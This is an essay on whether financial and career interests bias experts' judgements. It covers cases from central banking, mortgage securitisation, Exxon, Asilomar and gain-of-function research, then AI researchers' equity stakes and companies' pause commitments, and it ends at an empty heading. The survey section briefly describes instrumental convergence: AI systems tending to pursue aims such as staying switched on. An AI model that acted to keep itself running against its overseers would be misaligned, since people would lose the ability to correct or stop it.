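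*Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues, 2020) collected 54 studies of how quantitative easing (QE) affected output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area. On average across the studies, bond purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output raised its output by 0.24% at the peak. Central bank economists found larger effects than academics did. Every central bank paper that looked at output reported a statistically significant effect, compared with half of the academic papers.

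The gap remained after Fabo and colleagues allowed for the different kinds of economic model the two groups tended to use. It was also much the same when they looked only at published papers, or gave more weight to papers with more citations. Academics have their own bias, because journals prefer to publish significant results. But that should have led them to report more significant effects, so it can't explain why they reported fewer.

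The researchers then followed the careers of the central bank authors, ranking job titles on a six-point scale and recording each author's first change of rank after a paper came out. A one standard deviation larger estimate of the effect on output was associated with a career outcome about half a rank better, equivalent to half the step from economist to senior economist. The link was stronger for senior staff.

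An ambitious economist who noticed this pattern might deliberately shade her results, or might sincerely come to prefer methods that produce larger effects. But the pattern doesn't show that the estimates caused the promotions. Economists who share their employer's outlook may both find larger effects and get on better with the people who promote them. Fabo and colleagues suggest that people who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks while sceptics stay in universities, though they had no direct evidence of this.

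The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, offers a partial test because its leaders openly criticised QE. If central banks simply attract people who believe in intervention, Bundesbank economists should also have been optimistic about QE. But studies with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic studies did, which suggests that economists were following their bosses. The evidence is statistically weak, though, and German economists who already disliked QE may have been drawn to work at the Bundesbank.

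The gap could also arise without any economist being biased, if managers decide which papers the public sees, because a paper they stopped would not be among the 54 studies. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 24 central banks, which together employed more than 750 research economists. Managers always reviewed papers before release at 38% of the banks and often did so at another 21%. At a third of the banks, the board at least sometimes had to approve publication. Something similar seems to have happened at the World Bank, where, according to The Economist, senior officials held up a study suggesting that foreign aid had leaked into the offshore accounts of local elites. The World Bank released the study in February 2020 after a substantial delay.

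Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek objected in 2022 that some of Fabo and colleagues' findings lost statistical significance when extreme estimates counted for less. Fabo and colleagues replied that most of those estimates came from influential central bank papers in respectable journals, and that they saw no reason to give them less weight. Weale had sat on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee and had published an estimate favourable to QE, so he had a stake in the answer. But three of the four economists he criticised also held posts at central banks, and they had reached a conclusion that embarrassed their employers. The economists' jobs can't settle the dispute, which depends on how to treat outliers.

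### Mortgage traders who bought houses

The economists' published findings can't show what they believed in private. There is better evidence of private beliefs in the finance industry, because people who sold mortgage investments also bought homes.

Between 2000 and 2006, house prices doubled across 20 large American cities. Banks encouraged the boom by bundling mortgages and selling investors a share of the repayments, a practice called securitisation. The conclusion that prices were about to fall threatened people in that business. After the crash, many people believed that insiders had known this and kept selling. The official inquiry wrote that "Alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

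Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this view by using property records to trace the homes bought and sold by 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, most of them vice presidents and managing directors. They took the names from the 2006 attendance list of the industry's main conference. For comparison, they also traced the home purchases and sales of 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

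If the managers knew that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes during the boom, or at least avoided buying more. But they were no more likely than the analysts to sell. In 2005, for every 100 managers who owned a home, there were about 12 purchases of a second home or moves to a more expensive one, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference between the managers and the lawyers could have been due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply than in New York.

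By the end of 2010, all three groups would have done better on average if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000 and bought no others. After adjustment for age, the managers' trading reduced their returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did.

These home purchases are strong evidence of what the managers believed, because their jobs gave them no reason to buy. A trader who privately expected a crash might still praise mortgage bonds to a client, since the client would bear the loss and the trader would keep the bonus. But he would bear any loss on his own beach house, and he wouldn't be buying it to persuade a client, colleague or regulator. Cheng and colleagues point out that buying a home is better evidence of someone's beliefs than holding shares in their employer, which people may do out of loyalty.

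The managers may also have bought homes to live in because they felt richer. Their average income at the time of purchase had risen by $92,000 since the years before the boom, compared with $57,000 for the analysts. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected his bonuses to stop, and so should have bought a home that was modest for his income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this, although their income data were patchy. The managers were also quick to sell the homes they had bought in 2004–2006 during 2007–2009, which suggests they had expected their high pay to last.

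There is little sign that they expected a crash and arranged for their lenders to take most of the loss. If they had, they would probably have borrowed a larger share of the price than other buyers, or bought in states where a lender can't pursue a borrower's other assets. They did neither to any noticeable extent. They could still have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, but such bets were difficult and expensive to make.

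The managers whose firms sold the securities did worst. Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. The issuers' trading in their own homes reduced their returns by about 6 percentage points more than the investors' did. This fits von Hippel and Trivers's argument that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers were the ones who knew of the risks. However, the managers were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of firm, and natural optimists may be more likely to go into selling.

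So most of these managers were probably sincere, but the study doesn't show why they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information correctly might have missed the bubble. The managers' home purchases also show only what they believed about the neighbourhoods where well-paid people live. A manager could have despised the subprime loans he was packaging without expecting prices to fall in his own street. In emails that later emerged in lawsuits, staff called some of those products garbage. The study's averages also don't rule out a minority who knew that prices would fall.

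### What Exxon's scientists projected

For the oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, the private evidence points the other way. The threatening conclusion was that burning its products would heat the planet enough to justify limits on their use. The company employed scientists to study the question from the late 1970s onwards.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), reviewed 32 internal ExxonMobil documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five published papers. Twelve of the projections came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, almost exactly the 0.19°C that academic and government scientists were projecting.

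Of the 16 projections, 63% agreed with the warming that followed, or 83% if those from the same graph or table are counted as one. Company scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. The United Nations' climate panel announced in 1995 that this warming had been detected.

In public, Exxon's leaders emphasised doubt. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would differ from those at 450, because the models weren't good enough. In an internal 1982 projection, the difference was 1.3°C.

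The company rejects this account. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists and that its research had produced nearly 150 papers, according to Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming*. In the same statement, quoted by Common Dreams, he accused critics of recasting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that the company won a New York case that went to trial in 2019, although the case was about what it had told investors.

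Spitler has a point about secrecy, because five of the twelve documents with projections were published papers. But that doesn't explain why the company's public statements differed from those papers. The company's critics have interests too. Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits against the industry, and a law firm on the plaintiffs' side paid Oreskes for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017. But the projections are in the company's own documents, and readers can compare them with the temperature record whatever they think of the people who collected them.

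Even so, the executives who spoke to the public were not the scientists who made the projections, so their statements may not have been strategic. Ed Garvey, who worked on climate research at Exxon in the late 1970s, told E&E News, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that the company never tried to steer his team's work. He described "our corporate board not listening", and a board that doesn't listen may sincerely believe its scientists are wrong. Raymond could have read the same memos as everyone else and convinced himself that the models were worthless. Tillerson could honestly have doubted a projection that was by then 33 years old.

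The best evidence of a deliberate strategy is an internal memo from 1988, which proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The company's scientists had put the uncertainty in their projections at about 21%, a range that excluded zero warming. The memo was therefore a plan for what the public should hear, and the company followed it for about two decades. Strategy explains the company's publicity better than sincere error does, but this doesn't establish what any particular executive believed. Property records would not help much, because where people buy a house doesn't reliably show whether they accept that the climate is warming.

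### Biologists who proposed a limit themselves

The doctors, central bankers, mortgage traders and oil executives mostly reached, or at least stated in public, the conclusion that suited them, but molecular biologists in the 1970s did not. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, had great potential, but bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus or for antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The threatening conclusion for biologists was that some of the most exciting experiments in their field were too dangerous to do yet.

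In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in the journal Science asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. Berg had already postponed one of his own, involving a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, after other biologists objected. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from the technique, also signed the letter. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

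About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments that might be more dangerous, and to keep deferring the riskiest ones. The American government issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. At the meeting, James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium to end, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law.

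Many biologists became less cooperative when other people tried to set the rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, and in 1977 Congress considered bills to regulate the research. Biologists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. Their resistance could have been self-interested, but by then they also had more evidence that the weakened laboratory bacteria they used were unlikely to cause disease. The government began to relax its guidelines within a few years, and the research caused no epidemic.

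### The dispute over influenza

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Work that makes a virus more transmissible or more harmful is often called gain-of-function research. Supporters said it would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics said it might start the kind of pandemic it was meant to prevent.

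That December, a US government advisory board recommended that the two teams publish their results without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the research, while defending it as important for public health. The board changed its mind in March, and both papers came out in full later that year.

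The argument resumed in 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at American government laboratories. A group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for limits on creating viruses that might cause a pandemic. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do such work safely. That October the American government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for work it classed as dangerous.

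| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Funding pause, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the terms | Leading scientists in the field | Flu researchers, under pressure from government advisers and the public | The American government |
| How long it lasted | Seven months, until a meeting that the letter had called for | Announced as 60 days, lasted a year | Three years and two months, with no end date at the start |
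| What it stopped | Experiments that few laboratories had begun | Follow-up work, after both teams had completed their main experiments | Projects that already had staff and grants |

How much each group stood to lose may explain much of the difference in response. In 1974 most biologists could work on something else for seven months, and because the pause applied to everyone, nobody would fall behind competitors by joining it. They were in the same position as the engineer who refuses to stop alone but would accept a rule that binds the whole industry. In 2014 a flu laboratory that had spent years studying how viruses spread couldn't change its subject so easily, and its staff didn't know how long they would have to wait.

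The biologists of 1974 had another advantage in that they set the terms themselves, so they could decide what counted as dangerous. Critics of Asilomar have since complained that the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The scientists also had selfish reasons to be careful. They and their staff would have been the first to catch anything that escaped, lawyers at the meeting warned them that they might be liable for accidents, and many hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians away. So Asilomar was not simply a case of people accepting a conclusion against their own interests.

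The flu researchers also paused their work, and for longer than the biologists of 1974, so the two cases are not simple opposites. The flu researchers had more reason to trust their judgement, since laboratories had handled dangerous viruses for decades, whereas nobody in 1974 knew how the new bacteria would behave. Many of the scientists who wanted limits in 2014 did not do this kind of work, so they had little to lose from limits. They could have been right about the risk because they had no stake in denying it, or wrong because they knew less about how such laboratories operate.

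Money was also starting to matter by the time of Asilomar. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use it. Berg later thought the timing had been crucial. In Nature in 2008, he advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

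## Do AI researchers resist limits because limits would cost them?

Berg's warning applies to AI because companies now employ many of the field's leading researchers and pay them partly in shares. Limits on capabilities research (any binding slowdown, cap, pause or condition) could make those shares less valuable. They could also imply that the researchers have spent their careers on something dangerous. Either possibility would give a researcher a reason to want the case for limits to be wrong.

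### What a limit would cost

OpenAI advertises salaries above $500,000 for some technical jobs, but many of its staff have made far more from shares. Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. The company bought back another $7 billion of shares from staff in August 2026 (Rahmoune, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, 2026). Meta offered some top researchers packages of $300 million in 2025.

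Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 each. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of theirs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the company's filing that, at the end of June, outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would have to pay to use them, and that about $48 billion of that had not vested. People who left would normally lose the unvested part, which averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September. The filing doesn't show how the options are distributed, and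 early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

Anthropic also grants its staff restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Most vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Suppose a researcher joined in September 2025 and received units worth $1 million at $14.10 a share, the price investors paid that month according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. She would have about 70,900 units, worth $5.9 million at the offering price. If a quarter vest each year, she would lose $4.4 million by resigning after one year. If she stayed and a new limit on training lowered the share price by 30%, she would lose about $1.8 million.

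An AI researcher's opinion of the risk has almost no effect on whether a government imposes limits. She therefore loses little by believing she has nothing to fear, like the workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model before safety equipment came on the market.

Many people who have sold $30 million worth of shares kept others they were not allowed to sell, so they still have a lot to lose. Even if money is the main influence on researchers' opinions, these people may not mind limits any less than colleagues who are still waiting to sell. Giving shares away doesn't remove the financial interest either. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated to charity in August 2026, Protos reports, and each of its seven co-founders has pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though the pledges aren't binding. Someone who plans to give her shares away is less likely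 to be greedy, but she still wants the price to stay high, because her charities will receive less if it falls.

### Looking the other way

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the field, describes a non-financial stake in his work. He began his research career in 1986 and for most of it thought of his work as a pure pursuit of knowledge. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument, but it didn't change how he felt about his work. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls "somehow looking the other way".

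He says his arguments for doing so are still common among AI researchers. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He thought society would benefit from AI long before it became dangerous, and that nobody could yet design safety measures for human-level AI because it would probably work quite differently from existing systems.

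When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 then showed progress on the deliberate reasoning that he thought AI systems lacked. He now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such systems controllable.

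Bengio writes that this was hard to accept because it meant questioning the value of his work and his own sense of worth. He argues that most people want to see themselves as good, so they dismiss such thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He has a young grandchild, and on some days he wishes he could dismiss them too.

This is close to the account of dissonance that Kunda favoured, in which people resist evidence that they have freely done something harmful. But Bengio changed his mind when the evidence changed. Someone with no career at stake could also have ignored the danger in 2019, if they thought human-level AI was a century away, and taken it seriously in 2023. His search for ChatGPT's failures is hard to interpret too. He had spent more than two years on a method meant to supply the reasoning ChatGPT lacked, so its failures suggested his research was still needed. He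 may have been protecting that research rather than avoiding the thought of a catastrophe. Like Gioia, he was also describing his earlier state of mind after he had come to disagree with it.

Accounts like this come from people who have changed their minds. A researcher who still thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to describe looking away from it, and will usually explain their doubts instead. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports some of these doubts from a survey of AI experts. One respondent complained that a passage about rapid progress extrapolated naively from a few data points. Another thought that neural networks could never produce human-level general AI. Someone protecting a career could make the same objections as someone with nothing to lose, so we can't tell from the comments whether self-interest motivated them.

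Bengio asks people with strong positions on either side, including himself, to examine what biases might lie behind their certainty.

### Do people in industry worry less?

If a financial interest makes researchers play down the risk, people who work for companies should on average worry less than academics. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. He asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives each group's average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

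| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

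People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as the theory predicts. But they were less inclined to think that AGI was too far away to matter, or that safety work was a waste of time. Only 18 respondents worked in industry, so all these differences could be due to chance.

The survey was also too small to detect a realistic effect. A survey would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in debaters' factual beliefs.

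The safety researchers differ much more clearly from the others, but many of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried about the risk, and their careers also depend on that risk being real.

Field also asked how soon people should build AGI. Among industry respondents, 36% chose "as fast as possible", compared with 23% of academics. But the percentages suggest that only 14 people in industry answered and that five of them chose this option, so the gap would have disappeared if two of the five had chosen differently. Three-quarters of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon".

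Seniority might also matter, because people with longer careers have more past work to defend. Field recorded respondents' years of experience but compared them only between professions, so his results don't show whether senior researchers worry less.

The least worried respondents tended to know less about AI safety. Field asked how well they knew terms such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well. The better people knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, or methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those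 who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they have never come across the arguments. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and people who would find the subject unpleasant may avoid it, much as investors check their holdings less when prices fall. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, though, and deeper knowledge of the arguments might still have an effect.

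AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, has asked larger numbers of people. The share who said that society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in mid-2016 to 69% in mid-2022 and 70% in October 2023, although pay in the industry had grown a great deal since 2016. However, more safety research does capabilities researchers little harm and may even create jobs for them, so their views on the pace of AI progress are a better test. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one.

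### When a frightening belief suits the company

Interviews with researchers complicate the prediction that people in companies will worry less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. In the extreme case, known as an intelligence explosion, each generation of systems would design a better one, faster than the last. Seven of the researchers worked for leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked for other companies or nonprofits.

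Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the company researchers, who mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research. The company researchers said they often discussed the subject at work and their leaders encouraged it. Several academics described the opposite, and one said a colleague who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared for their funding.

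The belief that AI will soon do the work of scientists is convenient for an AI company because it attracts investors and recruits, and makes the work feel important. Some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. So company researchers who expect explosive progress may still be reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, although on a simple reading of Sinclair they should have been the ones who couldn't see the danger.

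A researcher might accept that AI will soon automate AI research, and even that this could end in disaster, without accepting that limits would help or that they should apply to her own employer. Only the last two conclusions directly threaten her career and the value of her shares. A survey of whether people are worried about AI therefore doesn't measure the beliefs that a financial interest would be most likely to affect.

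The belief in automated research is also inconvenient in some ways, since the researchers who hold it expect machines to do their jobs. One professor in the interviews said that companies would need fewer researchers and that "you become irrelevant". A PhD student, who was training to come up with new ideas, held the more comforting belief that language models couldn't come up with truly new ones.

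Field and colleagues heard two other explanations for the gap. Some participants said that firm believers in powerful AI tend to leave academia for the companies, which would be a selection effect. One former company researcher thought that people inside the companies had seen more. They remembered what systems could do two years earlier, and they remembered arguments that progress would stall, which had turned out to be wrong. If he is right, company researchers know something that academics don't. However, people who have watched years of rapid progress may also be too quick to assume that it will continue.

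The 25 participants were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews show the range of reasons people gave, but they can't show how common each view is.

### Objections to red lines

The interviews came closest to conclusions that would threaten researchers' own work when participants discussed red lines, thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Participants were split over whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to make the companies' work more transparent. That preference is convenient for researchers, because transparency would probably affect them much less than a limit that stopped their work.

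But people with less to lose raised many of the same objections as those still at the companies. A company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following the rules. Another thought AI might pass a threshold without much happening, in which case the rule would have blocked useful progress for nothing. A former company researcher also worried that early limits would hold back beneficial work and that late ones would be useless. A forecaster at a nonprofit argued that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to detect. Another nonprofit researcher preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to red lines.

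Honest disagreement explains this pattern better than financial interest does, because the nonprofit researchers had no AI company paying them to doubt red lines. Former employees are a less clear case, since they may still own shares or have friends at the company. People who share an objection can also differ in the weight they give it. To find out whether a stake affects that weight, researchers could ask everyone how likely a particular rule is to fail, and see whether employees with more shares give higher estimates.

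### The employees' letter

By 29 July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies had publicly supported preparations for limits by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, there is a real risk that AI capabilities will develop faster than people can understand or control them, and society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

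According to the statement, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The statement doesn't ask for a slowdown now. The signatories are in the same position as the engineer who refuses to stop alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his signature that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

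This is good evidence against the claim that their salaries prevent AI researchers in general from understanding the case for limits. Besides members of safety teams, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, whose job is to make AI more capable, and several of Anthropic's co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If a bigger stake always made people more resistant, these people would have been among the least likely to sign.

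The letter is weaker evidence of whether they would accept a limit that cost them money. Signing did not affect their pay or shares, and the tools it calls for may never exist. Junior staff at some of the companies also took little risk by signing, because so many senior people had signed, and a few may have hoped to please their bosses. A rule that slowed every company equally might not hurt the leading ones much, because it would also stop competitors from catching up.

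The signatories were probably a small minority of the companies' staff, though the statement doesn't break them down by company. Even if all 1,171 had worked for Anthropic, they would have made up only 22% of the 5,300 people it employed two months later, and many worked for much larger companies such as Google and Meta. The proportion was presumably higher among researchers, since the companies also employ people such as accountants and salespeople. Some people who didn't sign may have opposed the statement, while others may have thought it too weak, disliked public letters or never been asked.

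### A resignation before the shares vested

Researchers give up more by resigning than by signing a letter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, and Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later. His choice is strong evidence that he believed what he said. He may also have gained something by leaving, since he no longer had to take part in work he thought was dangerous.

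A single resignation doesn't refute the claim that money affects researchers' beliefs, because an effect that holds on average can have exceptions. Even if owning Anthropic shares makes it harder for its staff to accept the need for limits, some of them will accept it anyway.

Resignations also change later survey results. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think its work should stop, and ten of those 30 resign. The share who think so falls from 30% to 22%, although nobody has changed their mind. Critics who saw that drop in a survey might think money had influenced the researchers' beliefs, when it was caused by the resignations. Hiring can have the same effect if people who are worried about AI never apply.

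### Nobody has randomised the stake

No study has randomly assigned AI researchers to have or not have a financial interest in capabilities research. The experiments with debaters, agents and bargainers make it plausible that such an interest biases some researchers, and Bengio's account suggests that self-respect can bias them too. But selection and honest disagreement could explain everything the surveys and interviews have found so far.

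The rapid rise in Anthropic's share price may have made some of its researchers richer than others almost at random. Protos reports that investors paid $25.91 a share in February 2026 and $58.90 in May. Suppose Anthropic promised two new researchers $1 million in shares each, one at the February price and the other at the May price. At the offering price of $83, the first researcher's shares would be worth $3.2 million and the second's $1.4 million. Since neither could have known how fast the price would rise, the difference would have little to do with what they already thought about AI.

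Researchers could ask both groups, in confidence, how dangerous they think AI is and whether limits on training would help. If a financial stake changes beliefs, people with the earlier grants should be more doubtful about limits, provided the company hired the same kinds of people in both periods. Even a clear result would not test the motive Bengio describes, because both groups would have chosen to spend their working lives on capabilities research and would find it equally painful to conclude that they shouldn't have.

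## Do AI companies resist limits because they misjudge the risk?

Researchers' opinions rarely decide whether a limit takes effect, but the companies that employ them can slow down at any time by delaying their next model. Executives who judge the danger correctly may still carry on because they don't want to bear the cost of a delay alone, just as the battery engineer might refuse to bear the cost of a recall alone. So when a company carries on, critics may be wrong to conclude, as they often do, that its executives don't believe the danger is real.

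### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies must each choose whether to race or slow down. If both race, each earns 10. If both slow down, each earns 8, because their products arrive later but neither loses customers to the other. If only one slows down, it earns nothing and its rival earns 18. A disaster would cost each company 100, whichever of them caused it. The risk of one is 4% if both slow down, 12% if one races and 20% if both race. The executives of both companies judge all these figures correctly. The table gives a company's earnings minus its average loss from a disaster.

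| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 − 12 = −12 |
| It races | 18 − 12 = 6 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

Each company does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. So both race and get −10, although both would get 4 if they both slowed down. Each would gain 14 from a rule that bound them both, so its executives could sincerely support such a rule while refusing to slow down alone. They would prefer the rule to no rule even if they expected the rival to break it secretly half the time, because obeying it would give their company an average of −4 rather than −10.

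In this example, each company that races adds 8 percentage points to the risk. With the other values unchanged, executives should slow down alone only if they think racing adds more than 10 points, but they gain from a binding rule if they think it adds more than 1. Executives who believe the figure is 2 will therefore act the same way as executives who believe it is 9. Their refusal to slow down alone is not evidence that they have talked themselves into a low estimate.

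Opposing a rule that binds everyone is better evidence that executives underestimate the risk, but they could also oppose it with an accurate estimate. A company can't lose more than it is worth. If its executives count only a loss of 10 to shareholders, and not the harm to everyone else, each company gets 8 when they all race and 7.6 when they all slow down.

Executives' support for a rule doesn't prove that they are worried, either. If the rule also kept new competitors out, so that each company earned 12 instead of 8, both companies would gain from it even if racing added nothing to the risk.

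### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that promise.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the company might not be able to meet the requirements for more capable models by itself. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost,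 the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

Competition explains the change better than a drop in Anthropic's estimate of the risk. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry needs to do. The game similarly separates slowing down alone from accepting a common rule. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company will adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. In the game, a company with a lead also does better by slowing down. If it could still earn 6 while slowing down alone, it would get −6 against a racing rival, compared with −10 if it raced.

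However, this explanation depends on a belief that also serves the company's interests. Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. If that is wrong, slowing down would not make the world less safe, but it would still hurt Anthropic's staff and investors. Someone who fully accepts that AI is dangerous can still reason their way to believing that their own company must stay in front.

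The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misread its tests. Williams and Freund point out that declaring a threshold crossed could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic says that when it was unsure, it applied the safeguards anyway, as it did in May 2025. But it says those safeguards were affordable, so the episode doesn't show how it would have read an equally unclear result that would have required a pause.

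Some critics think the original promise was misleading. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The company nevertheless let people think the promise was binding. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

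Internal records could distinguish between these explanations. Motivated reasoning would be suggested if executives' private estimates of the risk fell after they learned what the next safeguards would cost. If the estimates held steady while executives began to focus on rivals, competition would be the better explanation. If executives were telling each other in 2023 that they would never really pause, the promise to pause was strategic.

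### OpenAI's pauses

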